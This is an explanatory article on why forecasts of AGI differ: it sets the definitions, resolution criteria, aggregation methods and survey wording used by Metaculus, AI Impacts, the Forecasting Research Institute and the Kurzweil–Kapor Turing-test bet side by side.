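# Definitions of AGI in forecasts: why Metaculus, expert surveys and transformative-AI estimates give different dates

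## What a forecast of AGI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI with abilities as broad as a human's, but the term has no agreed definition. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes it as the label of a small minority of researchers who wanted to build general AI directly while most of the field worked on specific problems. The label has since spread far beyond that minority, and many people now forecast when AGI will arrive.

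Forecasts of AGI give dates almost ninety years apart. In September 2025, forecasters answering the question *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) on the forecasting website Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI by April 2027. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected AGI by 2050, if it comes this century. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives two dates from a single survey of AI researchers, 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Each date is a median, meaning that the forecast gives the event a 50% chance of happening by then.

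The date in an AGI forecast depends on six choices: the event, the rule for deciding that it has happened, the people asked, the wording of the question, the way their answers are combined, and the time of asking. Some forecasts don't define the event. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October 2026, lists nine predictions for the following twelve months, the last of which is "AGI 2027". Benaich scores old predictions, and the report counts two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. A prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. But as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the AGI prediction has no definition, so it has no conditions to score.

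A vague term can still be useful for planning. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for being inside the cloud, even though none of them will be able to name the step on which they entered it. But the term becomes less useful as AGI gets closer. Scoring a forecast requires an operationalisation, which turns the vague idea into conditions that people can check, and resolution criteria, which are the written rules for when and how the question closes.

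### Four kinds of bar

The bar is the set of conditions that an AI system must meet for the event to count. Metaculus uses a list of tests. Its question on weakly general AI asks when someone will have devised, tested and publicly announced a single system that passes four of them. People who disagree about the nature of intelligence can still agree on whether a system passed. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that a checkable list always covers less than the idea behind it, and that such questions therefore probably produce earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions.

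Surveys more often compare machines with human workers. Müller and Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 because they wanted a term not already tied to any camp. They defined it as machine intelligence that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not tell what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had specified whether "most" meant most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people have.

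Forecasts use the name HLMI (high-level machine intelligence) for different definitions. Grace and colleagues, who run the AI Impacts surveys, kept the name but require machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 from its own forecasters for "HLMI", which there means being better than humans at every cognitive task. Even specialists confuse these definitions. Sarma and colleagues quote Müller and Bostrom's less demanding definition when they discuss the 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116, but the researchers who gave those dates had read Grace and colleagues' much stricter one.

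A forecast can also define its threshold by AI's effect on the economy. Sarma and colleagues trace the term "transformative AI" (TAI) to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often express this as a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Whether AI meets such a threshold depends on laws, investment and demand as well as on what the AI can do, so two forecasters who agree about the technology may still give different dates.

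Finally, a forecast can let judges decide whether AGI has arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute partly does this. It defines AGI by comparison with human professionals, but its panelists forecast the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. A market on the prediction site Manifold, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, took its event from Metaculus but made the outcome depend on agreement among industry experts. One trader bet against it because Metaculus requires a unified system. Another refused to bet, saying that industry experts are biased. The first trader was relying on Metaculus's tests and the second on the rule for settling the bet. These can give different answers, because experts may call a system AGI when it has failed one of the tests, or decline to do so when it has passed them all.

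### What the bar covers

Both of Grace and colleagues' definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", which means respondents should estimate when AI could do something rather than when people will widely use it to do so. For the individual tasks in the survey, Grace and colleagues define a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in less than a year, whether or not the lab would choose to. Under the survey's wording, full automation of labor (FAOL), the event dated to 2116, would have arrived even if humans still held every job, so long as machines could be built to do each one better and more cheaply.

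The 2116 estimate is easy to misread. Sarma and colleagues write that it "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but the question expressly excludes deployment. Some of the researchers who answered may have misread the question the same way, which Grace and colleagues list as a possible reason for the late date.

The distinction matters more when the lag between the two is longer. Sarma and colleagues separate three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it enters products and workflows; and when it measurably changes productivity, labor markets or national security. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users two months after its launch. If AGI's effects take as long to appear as electricity's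 did, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

Several definitions require more than the existence of a capable system but less than its widespread use. The Metaculus question on weakly general AI requires a public announcement, so a system that a lab kept secret would not count. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a system to be commercially available and to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor, but it does not require that anyone has bought it.

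Definitions of AGI also differ on whether it must do physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AGI to beat the 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Impacts definition says "every task" and doesn't exempt physical ones, and respondents had to think about truck drivers and surgeons before they reached the question about full automation. A forecaster who expects software to improve quickly and robots slowly should give very different dates for the two definitions.

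A forecast also has to specify whether one system must do everything. Metaculus requires a single system that can do everything on its list, and the Forecasting Research Institute also describes one. But a collection of specialised machines, such as surgical robots and self-driving trucks, could in principle achieve full automation of labor without any one of them being general.

### How a spread of beliefs becomes one date

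A careful forecaster does not believe in a single date. What the forecaster has is a probability distribution, which spreads 100 percentage points over the possible years and leaves some for "never". Take an invented forecaster who, at the end of 2026, spreads them like this:

| AGI arrives in | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 10% | 40% |
| 2030 | 10% | 50% |
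| 2031–2040 | 25% | 75% |
| 2041–2100 | 15% | 90% |
| Never | 10% | |

The running total reaches 50% at the end of 2030, which is the median. It passes 25% during 2028 and reaches 75% at the end of 2040. These are the lower and upper quartiles, and half of the probability lies between them. Metaculus also publishes a median and quartiles. Its median was April 2027, its quartiles were January 2026 and May 2030, and 2.2% of the probability lay beyond the year 2200. Both distributions extend further after the median than before it.

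If someone asks the invented forecaster for a "timeline", "two years" is a fair answer, because 2028 is the most likely single year. So is "four years", the median. The mean is the sum of each year multiplied by its chance, but "never" has no year to multiply. Any chance of "never" above zero therefore makes the mean infinite if "never" counts as infinitely far away, and undefined otherwise. One can drop the "never" row, rescale the remaining 90 points to 100 and take a conditional mean, which is about 2037, or eleven years away. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a short note on the forum LessWrong, sets out this problem and suggests that most people probably mean the median. At least one reader replied that they usually think of the most likely year, which makes timelines look shorter.

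Some newspapers have confused a forecast's most likely year with its median. Daniel Kokotajlo is a co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, as Forethought presents it, peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. In early 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back the date. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had compared an old most likely year with the output of a new model run with median settings. Kokotajlo's median did move from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, but part of the reported delay came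 from comparing two different statistics.

The possibility that AGI never arrives also complicates medians, though to a lesser degree. The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Someone with exactly these views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%) and a 60% chance by 2065, the panel's upper quartile (three-quarters of 80%). The unconditional median would therefore fall between 2050 and 2065.

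Combining many people's answers raises the same problem. Müller and Bostrom asked each respondent for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers pulled the mean up. Both figures exclude the seven people who ticked "never". AI Futures Project takes the median of its forecasters' medians, which discards each person's uncertainty. Grace and colleagues keep that uncertainty by fitting a curve to three points from each researcher and then averaging the curves.

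### Who answers, in what words, and when

The mix of respondents can determine a survey's result. Müller and Bostrom asked four groups the same question. People at two conferences on AGI, who supplied 72 of the 170 responses, gave a median of 2040, while the other three groups gave medians of 2048 or 2050. The overall median was also 2040.

The wording of a survey question can also shift the forecast date by many years. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the years by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. They asked the other half how likely HLMI was within fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The first group's answers put the 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Respondents were assigned to the two versions at random, so differences between the groups can hardly explain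 a gap of that size. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight.

AI Impacts' date for HLMI moved from 2060 in its 2022 survey to 2047 in its 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods mentions a further round in 2024, whose results were still unpublished in October 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked various groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. AI experts had underestimated progress, and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in past forecasting tournaments, had underestimated it even more. Those who had expected too much were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they had overestimated only slightly. Researchers gave the 2047 and 2116 dates in the autumn of 2023, before any of the forecasts Todd scored and before any of the progress used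 to score them.

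## Metaculus's two questions, which resolve on lists of tests

Metaculus keeps its AGI questions open, so forecasters can update their predictions as news arrives, while a survey's dates become outdated after it closes. It has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, opened in January 2020, and a harder one about "general" AI, opened that August. People who quote "the Metaculus date for AGI" may mean either, and the two medians have been roughly three to six years apart since early 2025.

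### How 1,800 forecasts become one date

Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that anyone can sign up and forecast. On a question about a date, each user draws a probability curve over possible dates by combining up to five bell-shaped curves, and can leave some probability beyond the last date on the chart. Metaculus merges the users' curves into a "Community Prediction" and displays its median. Unlike in a prediction market, users state their probabilities directly and earn points for accuracy once the question resolves.

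Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight. It numbers users' latest forecasts from oldest (n = 1) to newest and weights each in proportion to e^√n. On a question with 1,800 standing forecasts, about the size of both AGI questions, the newest 60 carry half of the weight and the newest 200 carry more than nine-tenths. A forecast entered in 2021 and never updated has almost no influence, and the published median mostly reflects the couple of hundred people who forecast most recently.

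Only Metaculus's administrators can resolve a question, and they treat its criteria much like a legal contract. If the facts remain unclear, they resolve it as "ambiguous". If the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them, or if one of its assumptions turned out to be false, they annul it. Forecasters receive no score in either case. Both AGI questions can stay open until about 2200, so there is plenty of time in which an assumption could fail.

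Metaculus has a good record on shorter questions. For those that resolved in 2021, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.108, on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. But those questions had all closed within a few years of opening, so their scores don't measure how well the same method works for an event that may be decades away and has never happened.

### The easier list

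As the question on weakly general AI stood in March 2023, Metaculus required a single system that could do four things:

- consistently pass a Turing test like the one behind the Loebner Silver Prize, a former award for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to parse (in "the lid didn't fit the jar because it was too wide", the reader has to work out what "it" is);
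- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, working only from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from visual input and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

The question describes all four as easy for a typical college-educated person. In 2016 the required SAT score was 600 out of 800.

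The system also has to be "unified". It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or name the objects on the screen while it plays the game. This rule is meant to exclude a bundle of separate programs, one per test. A developer could arguably satisfy it by training one large neural network further on exactly these four tasks, though apparently nobody has thought this worth doing. The network would have no separable parts, but it would be no more general than before.

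A public demonstration can settle the question, and so can a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. The resolution date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the ruling comes months later.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, argued that the Turing test was the most difficult of the four criteria because it is the only one with opponents. In the format the post describes, four judges each questioned four pairs, each made up of a bot and a human, for 25 minutes per pair. A silver medal required the bot to fool half of the judges. A judge who finds a weak point can spend the rest of the 25 minutes on it. The bot must also hide knowledge that a person would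 be unlikely to have. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the lesser bronze medal in 2018, pointed out that a person asked for the population of Norway would probably have no idea. The last contest, in 2019, had no judges, and the organisers then discontinued the prize, so any ruling on this criterion now has to rest on a comparable test.

AI models have plausibly met three of the four criteria. In a tally dated 14 February 2026, which Blockchain News reposted, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, credited OpenAI models with all but the Atari game. He credited GPT-3 (2020) with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 (2023) with the SAT, and GPT-4.5 (2025) with the Turing test.

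The tally is generous. GPT-3's published score on Winogrande, the data set that Metaculus gives as an example, was below 80%. GPT-4.5 passed its Turing test in five-minute conversations, a fifth of the Loebner length. Developers rarely disclose their training data in enough detail for anyone to count the SAT exams in it. The tally also combines three different models, but Metaculus requires a single system. This is probably the smallest problem, since newer models generally keep older models' abilities and add to them.

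### GPT-6 Astra and Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge sends an explorer through a maze of ladders, keys and traps. Rewards are so rare that early game-playing programs, which learned by trial and error, had almost nothing to learn from. By 2025 some people thought the game was no longer hard for AI and that meeting the requirement was a formality. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* (2025) argued that the Metaculus question had been "resolved in spirit" since 2020. To support this, the post's author built a simplified game of the same kind and gave it to Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser.

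Operator worked out what most of the objects did, then got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see that it was moving up. It reached the goal after about ten minutes and several hints, including one that it was climbing. The author concluded that Operator satisfied the criterion's original intention. But the criterion requires playing the real game from visual input alone, and Operator failed at interpreting the visual input.

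In September 2026 a video showed GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger OpenAI model, playing the real game. Whether such a performance meets the criterion depends on details that are easy to miss in a video.

First, the system must explore all 24 rooms, so a run that reaches the end of the level by a shorter route would not count.

The criterion also leaves unclear whether the 100 hours include the pauses that language models often need to think before they act. The limit is generous if only time in the game counts, but if thinking counts too, a model that thinks for a minute before each second of play would reach it after about an hour and forty minutes of actual play. The phrase "the equivalent of" real-time play favours the first reading, since it suggests that whoever wrote the question had simulated or interrupted play in mind.

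The word "learn" is harder to interpret. In 2020 the natural candidate was a program that started with no knowledge of the game and improved by playing it. A large language model may have been trained on walkthroughs. The criteria limit the number of SAT exams in the training data but not the number of guides to Montezuma's Revenge, so a literal reader could accept such a model. A stricter reader would require the model to improve during play. The model must also use the standard controls, which excludes outside software that plans the route or converts the screen into text.

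Even a flawless run would meet only one of the four criteria. Astra itself would still have to pass the other three, or OpenAI would have to state credibly that Astra could.

Metaculus had not resolved the question as of its latest available listing, which dates from late July or, more likely, late October 2026. The easier question had gained 65 comments since 20 June, and the harder one 16. Something specific to the easier question evidently prompted the extra comments, and the video would explain them. The lower quartile of the forecast was 23 September 2026. If the listing is from October, forecasters were giving a chance of about one in four that a qualifying system had already appeared and was only awaiting a ruling.

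### The harder list

Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set a more demanding list. The original wording survives in a copy on another forecasting site, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Again one unified system has to do everything:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio files, and in which the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine;
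- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, when equipped with suitable robotic hardware and given instructions written for people;
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a collection called APPS, counting only its first answer to each.

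The tasks on the harder list need only be ones that "some humans" can do, whereas the easier list was meant to be within a typical graduate's ability. One successful demonstration is enough for the Turing test and the model car, and a "sufficiently similar" demonstration also counts.

The knowledge criterion has since become slightly easier. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* and *Metaculus AGI Question*, which preserve the page as it was in February and March 2026, give the 90% average but no minimum for each subject. Forecasters in 2021 and 2026 were therefore predicting slightly different events.

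AI has met the knowledge criterion, since OpenAI's o1 averaged more than 90% on MMLU in 2024. The programming criterion is harder to judge because developers have moved on to newer tests. An early attempt with GPT-4 solved 22% of APPS, and most of the stronger models that followed have no published score. Today's best models could very likely pass, but someone has to run the test or vouch for the result. Assembling the model car looks like the main obstacle, since robots have improved more slowly than software.

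### The arithmetic of a list

In both questions, the event happens only when one system meets every condition. This can be long after each condition has been met separately.

If some system has a 50% chance of meeting each of four criteria by 2030, and the criteria are independent, the chance that all four are met by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that either all four are met by then or none are, the chance stays at 50%. Under independence, each criterion needs about an 84% chance for the full list to reach 50%. A forecaster who considers each test separately and judges each "more likely than not by 2030" could therefore give a date for the full list that is far too early.

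In practice the criteria are correlated, and some are harder to meet than others. A better language model will usually do better on the Turing test, the knowledge test and the programming test, but not necessarily on the robotic one. If the three software criteria each have a 95% chance of being met by 2030 and the robotic one has a 40% chance, the chance of meeting all four is 34% assuming independence. It can't exceed 40% under any correlation. The date therefore depends mostly on the slowest criterion.

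Metaculus forecasts put each full list of tests later than a single test on it. In October 2025, a related forecast listed beside Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) put a long adversarial Turing test at May 2029, while the median for the full harder list was October 2033, more than four years later. The gap is smaller for the easier list. During 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) expected an AI to learn the game in under half an hour by the first half of 2026, and Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI about a year or more after that.

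### Why the dates receded and came back

When the harder question opened in 2020, its median forecast was about 50 years away, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. By March 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4, the timelines were much shorter, at two years for the easier question and ten for the harder one (Leong 2023, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*). That July, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported forecasts of January 2026 for the easier question and October 2031 for the harder one.

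The later history is less tidy. In December 2024 the median for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was December 2026. Two months later, the median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. The easier date went on receding until about June 2026. The harder one receded for only about eight months and then came back unevenly:

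| Seen in | Weakly general AI | Years away | General AI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 2.0 | | |
| February 2025 | | | April 2030 | 5.2 |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | 1.6 | | |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | 1.8 | October 2033 | 8.0 |
| February 2026 | | | April 2033 | 7.1 |
| March 2026 | | | September 2032 | 6.5 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 2.0 | February 2033 | 6.6 |
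| Probably October 2026 | September 2027 | 0.9 | November 2030 | 4.0 |

Metaculus forecasters put weakly general AI a little over two years away in March 2023, and still two years away in June 2026. A forecast date can recede simply because time passes, so the later date is not enough to conclude that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI or that AI had stalled.

The December 2024 forecast shows how. Its lower quartile was 10 September 2025, so forecasters gave a 25% chance that the event would happen by then, but it didn't. A forecaster who learned nothing else in those nine months would have to remove those 25 percentage points and scale the remaining 75 up to 100. The new median would be the date at which the old curve reached 62.5% (25 plus half of 75). Interpolating between the published quartiles puts that date around the end of 2027, a year later than the old median.

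The actual median in September 2025 was April 2027. It had moved four months later, when the passage of time alone would have moved it about twelve. The same calculation for June 2026 gives a date around the end of 2028, and the actual median was June 2028. So the date moved later because time kept passing without the question resolving, even as forecasters were on balance becoming more optimistic than their old curve implied.

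This doesn't fully explain the delay on the harder question. Its lower quartile in February 2025 was October 2026, so little of its probability had expired by October 2025. The same correction would have moved the median from April 2030 to some time in 2031, but it moved to October 2033. At least two years of that delay must come from forecasters changing their minds or from different forecasters taking part. Because of the weighting, the date moves later if the 200 most recent forecasters are more sceptical than the 200 before them, even if nobody has changed their mind.

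The tests can also delay the resolution date while AI improves. Progress may come in areas that the list doesn't cover, or on criteria that systems have already met. And because the question resolves on a demonstration or a claim, it stays open if a system has the required capability but nobody demonstrates or claims it. Researchers who have moved on to harder benchmarks have little reason to spend 100 hours on an Atari game from 1984, or to report scores on a programming test that no longer separates good models from better ones.

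Between Metaculus's listing of 20 June 2026 and the latest one, the easier question's date moved more than nine months earlier and the harder question's date moved 27 months earlier. In October, Todd reviewed their own March 2025 article, which many readers had dismissed as hype, and found that its projections for the end of 2026 had been too slow, so the forecasters weren't alone in expecting too little progress. Neither Metaculus date has followed a steady trend, however. The harder question's date had already moved from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 that September, so a change of two years within a few months is well within its usual range.

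The uncertainty around the medians is also wide. In the latest listing, the middle half of the probability for general AI runs from March 2028 to October 2036. Manifold's copy of the question has given an expected year of 2036, but it has only 23 traders, and an expected year is a mean rather than a median.

### Too strict and too lax

80,000 Hours objects that the harder definition is too strict because it includes robotics. A system might do most jobs that people do at a computer, or speed up scientific research, and still be unable to assemble a model car. The Metaculus date could therefore be years too late for anyone worried about the effects of such a system.

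80,000 Hours also considers the definition too lax. Nothing on the list requires a system to work towards a goal for weeks or to have an original scientific idea. The longest timed test lasts two hours. A system could pass all four tests and still be useless as an employee, because jobs consist largely of long projects, interruptions and problems that nobody wrote down in advance.

A defender could point out that the two-hour interrogation is broad, since the judges may ask about anything, including how the candidate would plan a long project or why an experiment failed. But it doesn't test whether a machine can do long work, because the machine only has to do as well as a human could in the same two hours, and no human finishes a research project in that time.

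The two objections imply opposite errors in the date, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The Metaculus date will be later than the arrival of AI that can do a remote job, the milestone most people care about, if robotics is the last obstacle, and earlier if robots learn to assemble scale models while AI still loses track of long projects. Whether a forecaster treats the date as an upper or a lower estimate for that milestone depends on which problem they expect to take longer to solve.

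The creator of the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worried about the second case, a rigid model that passes the tests but can't acquire new abilities of its own. The market resolves according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI. In April 2026 it gave a 76% chance that the question would prove too weak, but with seven traders, that figure reflects little more than the opinions of a few people.

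### The criteria or the idea of AGI

Metaculus scores forecasters on the written criteria. Its users and readers have argued for years over whether forecasters predict when those criteria will be met or when AGI, as they understand it, will arrive.

When the medians stood at 2027 and 2032, some critics found them implausibly early for anyone who had read the questions' conditions, and concluded that forecasters were going by their general feeling about AI. They pointed out that ordinary chatbots are easy to identify because they respond with a polite lecture when asked for instructions for making a chemical weapon. A company could train a model to behave like a person in such a conversation, but it has little commercial reason to, and the question resolves only when somebody has built a system that passes. The limit on SAT exams in the training data has nothing to do with intelligence, and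 a model trained on much of the internet has probably exceeded it.

The harder question's page offers some support for this. Users there vote on "key factors" that could bring the date forward or push it back. Longterm Wiki's copy of the page shows eight factors as of March 2026, including a war over Taiwan, US government regulation, a shortage of funding for AI companies and the reliability of AI agents on tasks of more than 50 steps. None mentions robots, Turing tests, MMLU or APPS. The people who vote on key factors aren't necessarily the forecasters who set the median, but they were evidently thinking about AI progress in general.

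Even people who follow the questions closely mix up the lists. The 2025 post about Operator lists a two-hour Turing test among the conditions for weakly general AI, but that test belongs to the harder question. The labels add to the confusion. An early version of the easier question used "an artificial general intelligence" to mean a system that passes its four tests, and at least one reader read a median of 2042 as a forecast of AI better than humans at all relevant tasks.

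Experienced users reply that checking how a question's wording differs from its title is a basic habit on Metaculus, and that the scoring rewards it. That incentive is weak here because the questions may not be scored for decades. The order of the forecast dates is better evidence of careful reading. The single tests have earlier dates than the lists that include them or similar tests, and the list that includes a robot has a later date than the list without one. Someone forecasting a vague "AGI" for every question would have no reason to keep the dates in that order.

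The forecasts are only partly consistent. In October 2025, 41 forecasters expected an AGI system to arrive 1.3 years after an AI passes the silver-medal Turing test. The question on weakly general AI requires a test of that type, and its median was then six years earlier than the median for general AI. Subtracting one median from another gives only a crude estimate of the gap, but that can't easily explain the difference between 1.3 years and six. Either the smaller group had a looser idea of AGI or the two groups disagreed badly. In December 2024, the forecast for weakly general AI also still put a 0.4% probability on arrival before 27 March 2020, more than four years earlier. Users who defend the site attribute such oddities to a lack of time, because nearly all forecasters are unpaid and there are thousands of questions, each needing regular updates.

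Reading the criteria closely can also lead to an early date, because they accept a developer's credible statement in place of a demonstration, allow a test "sufficiently similar" to the one described, and settle disputes by a vote of three people. A forecaster who expects the judges to be lenient about SAT exams or pauses for thought should give an earlier date than one who expects them to enforce every word. Much of what looks like careless reading could therefore be a prediction of how the judges will apply the criteria.

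In autumn 2026, a video of a model playing Montezuma's Revenge provided a rough test of whether forecasters follow the questions' criteria. The video bears directly on the easier question, but the harder question's list contains no video game. Forecasters who stuck to the criteria should therefore have moved the easier question's date a good deal and the harder question's date only a little. If the latest figures do come from October, the harder question's date moved nearly three times as far as the easier one's. That suggests forecasters were responding to AI progress in general, although forecasters who followed the criteria closely could have produced the same shift if they had also seen better robots.

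## The Kurzweil–Kapor bet and other long Turing tests

Both of Metaculus's lists include a Turing test, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bases his AGI date on one alone. Kurzweil expects a machine to pass by 2029 and has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing described a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then proposed giving the man's part to a machine, with a human as the other player, and asking whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. He set no length for the test. The two figures often quoted from his paper, five minutes of questioning and a 70% rate of correct identification, are part of a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not of the test itself,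 as *Who are you?* (2026) points out. In 1952 Turing said the judges should not be experts on machines, but some forecasting questions now require that they are.

### The rules of the bet

Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, staked $20,000 on whether any computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. Long Bets, which registers the wager, requires even odds and pays all winnings to charity, according to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. The bet therefore shows at most whether each man thought the probability was above or below 50% in 2002, since neither had to give a median date.

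*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the procedure. Kurzweil and Kapor each name one member of a committee, and a third member represents the middle ground. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the computer. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text message for two hours, for a total of 24 hours across all judges. The candidates may invent their life stories. Judges and foils may not use machine intelligence, which presumably would stop a judge in 2029 from asking a chatbot for advice.

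The computer has to meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must take it for a human. The judges also rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils. In this invented result, each judge names the lowest-ranked candidate as the machine:

| | Computer | Foil A | Foil B | Foil C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
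| Judge 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Judge 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Judge 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Median | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Judges 1 and 2 took foil C for the machine, so the computer fooled two of the three judges and met the first condition. But it failed the test because its median rank beat only foil C's, and it needed to match or beat the median ranks of two foils.

The ranking condition is stricter than it looks. If the judges couldn't tell the computer from the foils and each ranked the four candidates at random, the computer would fool at least two judges in 84% of trials but meet both conditions in only 56%, the same rate as a human in its place.

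Each session consists of at least three such trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. Over three trials, the indistinguishable computer's chance rises to 92% if it has to pass only one and falls to 18% if it has to pass all three. The committee would have to settle this, and its choice could decide the bet.

### Why Kurzweil expects a pass and Kapor does not

Kurzweil argues that a judge who can move freely between subjects can soon touch on all of human knowledge and experience, so no trick simpler than human intelligence would let a machine pass a properly designed test. The machine also has a harder job than the human foils, because it has to make up a human life and keep the story consistent for hours, which most people can't do.

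That argument explains why a pass would matter, but Kurzweil based his date on a separate one about hardware and brain science. In 2002 he expected ordinary chips to match the brain's processing power before 2020, and scientists to understand the brain well enough to recreate its powers "well within thirty years". The language models that now do well on Turing tests learned mostly from text, with little help from brain scans, so the date could turn out right even though much of the reasoning behind it was wrong.

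Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI depends both on computers passing the Turing test by then and on a pass indicating human-level intelligence. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes his later book, in which he expects computers to pass the test by the end of the 2020s, "indicating intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". Someone who doubts that a pass indicates human-level intelligence can accept his date for the pass and still expect AGI in some other year.

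Kurzweil has not treated every claimed pass as a win. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. They had used Turing's 70% prediction as the pass mark. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript, and expected a long period of dubious claims.

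Kapor argues that people learn mainly by living in a body among other people. In his view, most of what they know about physical sensation and emotion is tacit and unwritten, so a machine that learns from books will never acquire it. He could imagine a machine with a perfect SAT score, but not one that could fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it" who asked it about being human.

### How the long tests differ

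Metaculus's easier question requires a test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize, whose rules are vague about how expert the judges must be. Metaculus's staff noticed in old transcripts that judges had asked the chatbots Winograd schema questions. They concluded that the criterion means an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, so a pass in front of judges who know little about chatbots would not count.

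Matthew Barnett, who wrote Metaculus's harder AGI question, later wrote a stricter one for the site about the Turing test alone, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). Both the judges and the human participants must have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. The participants therefore know which kinds of behaviour are hard for a machine to copy, and they are trying to make it lose.

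| Test | Length | Judges | Media | Pass mark | Forecast (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner silver, as Metaculus's staff read it | 25 minutes per pair | Reasonably well informed | Text | Fool half of the judges | None of its own |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | 2 hours per candidate | No expertise required | Text | Fool two of three judges and rank level with or above two of three foils | 85% before 2030 |
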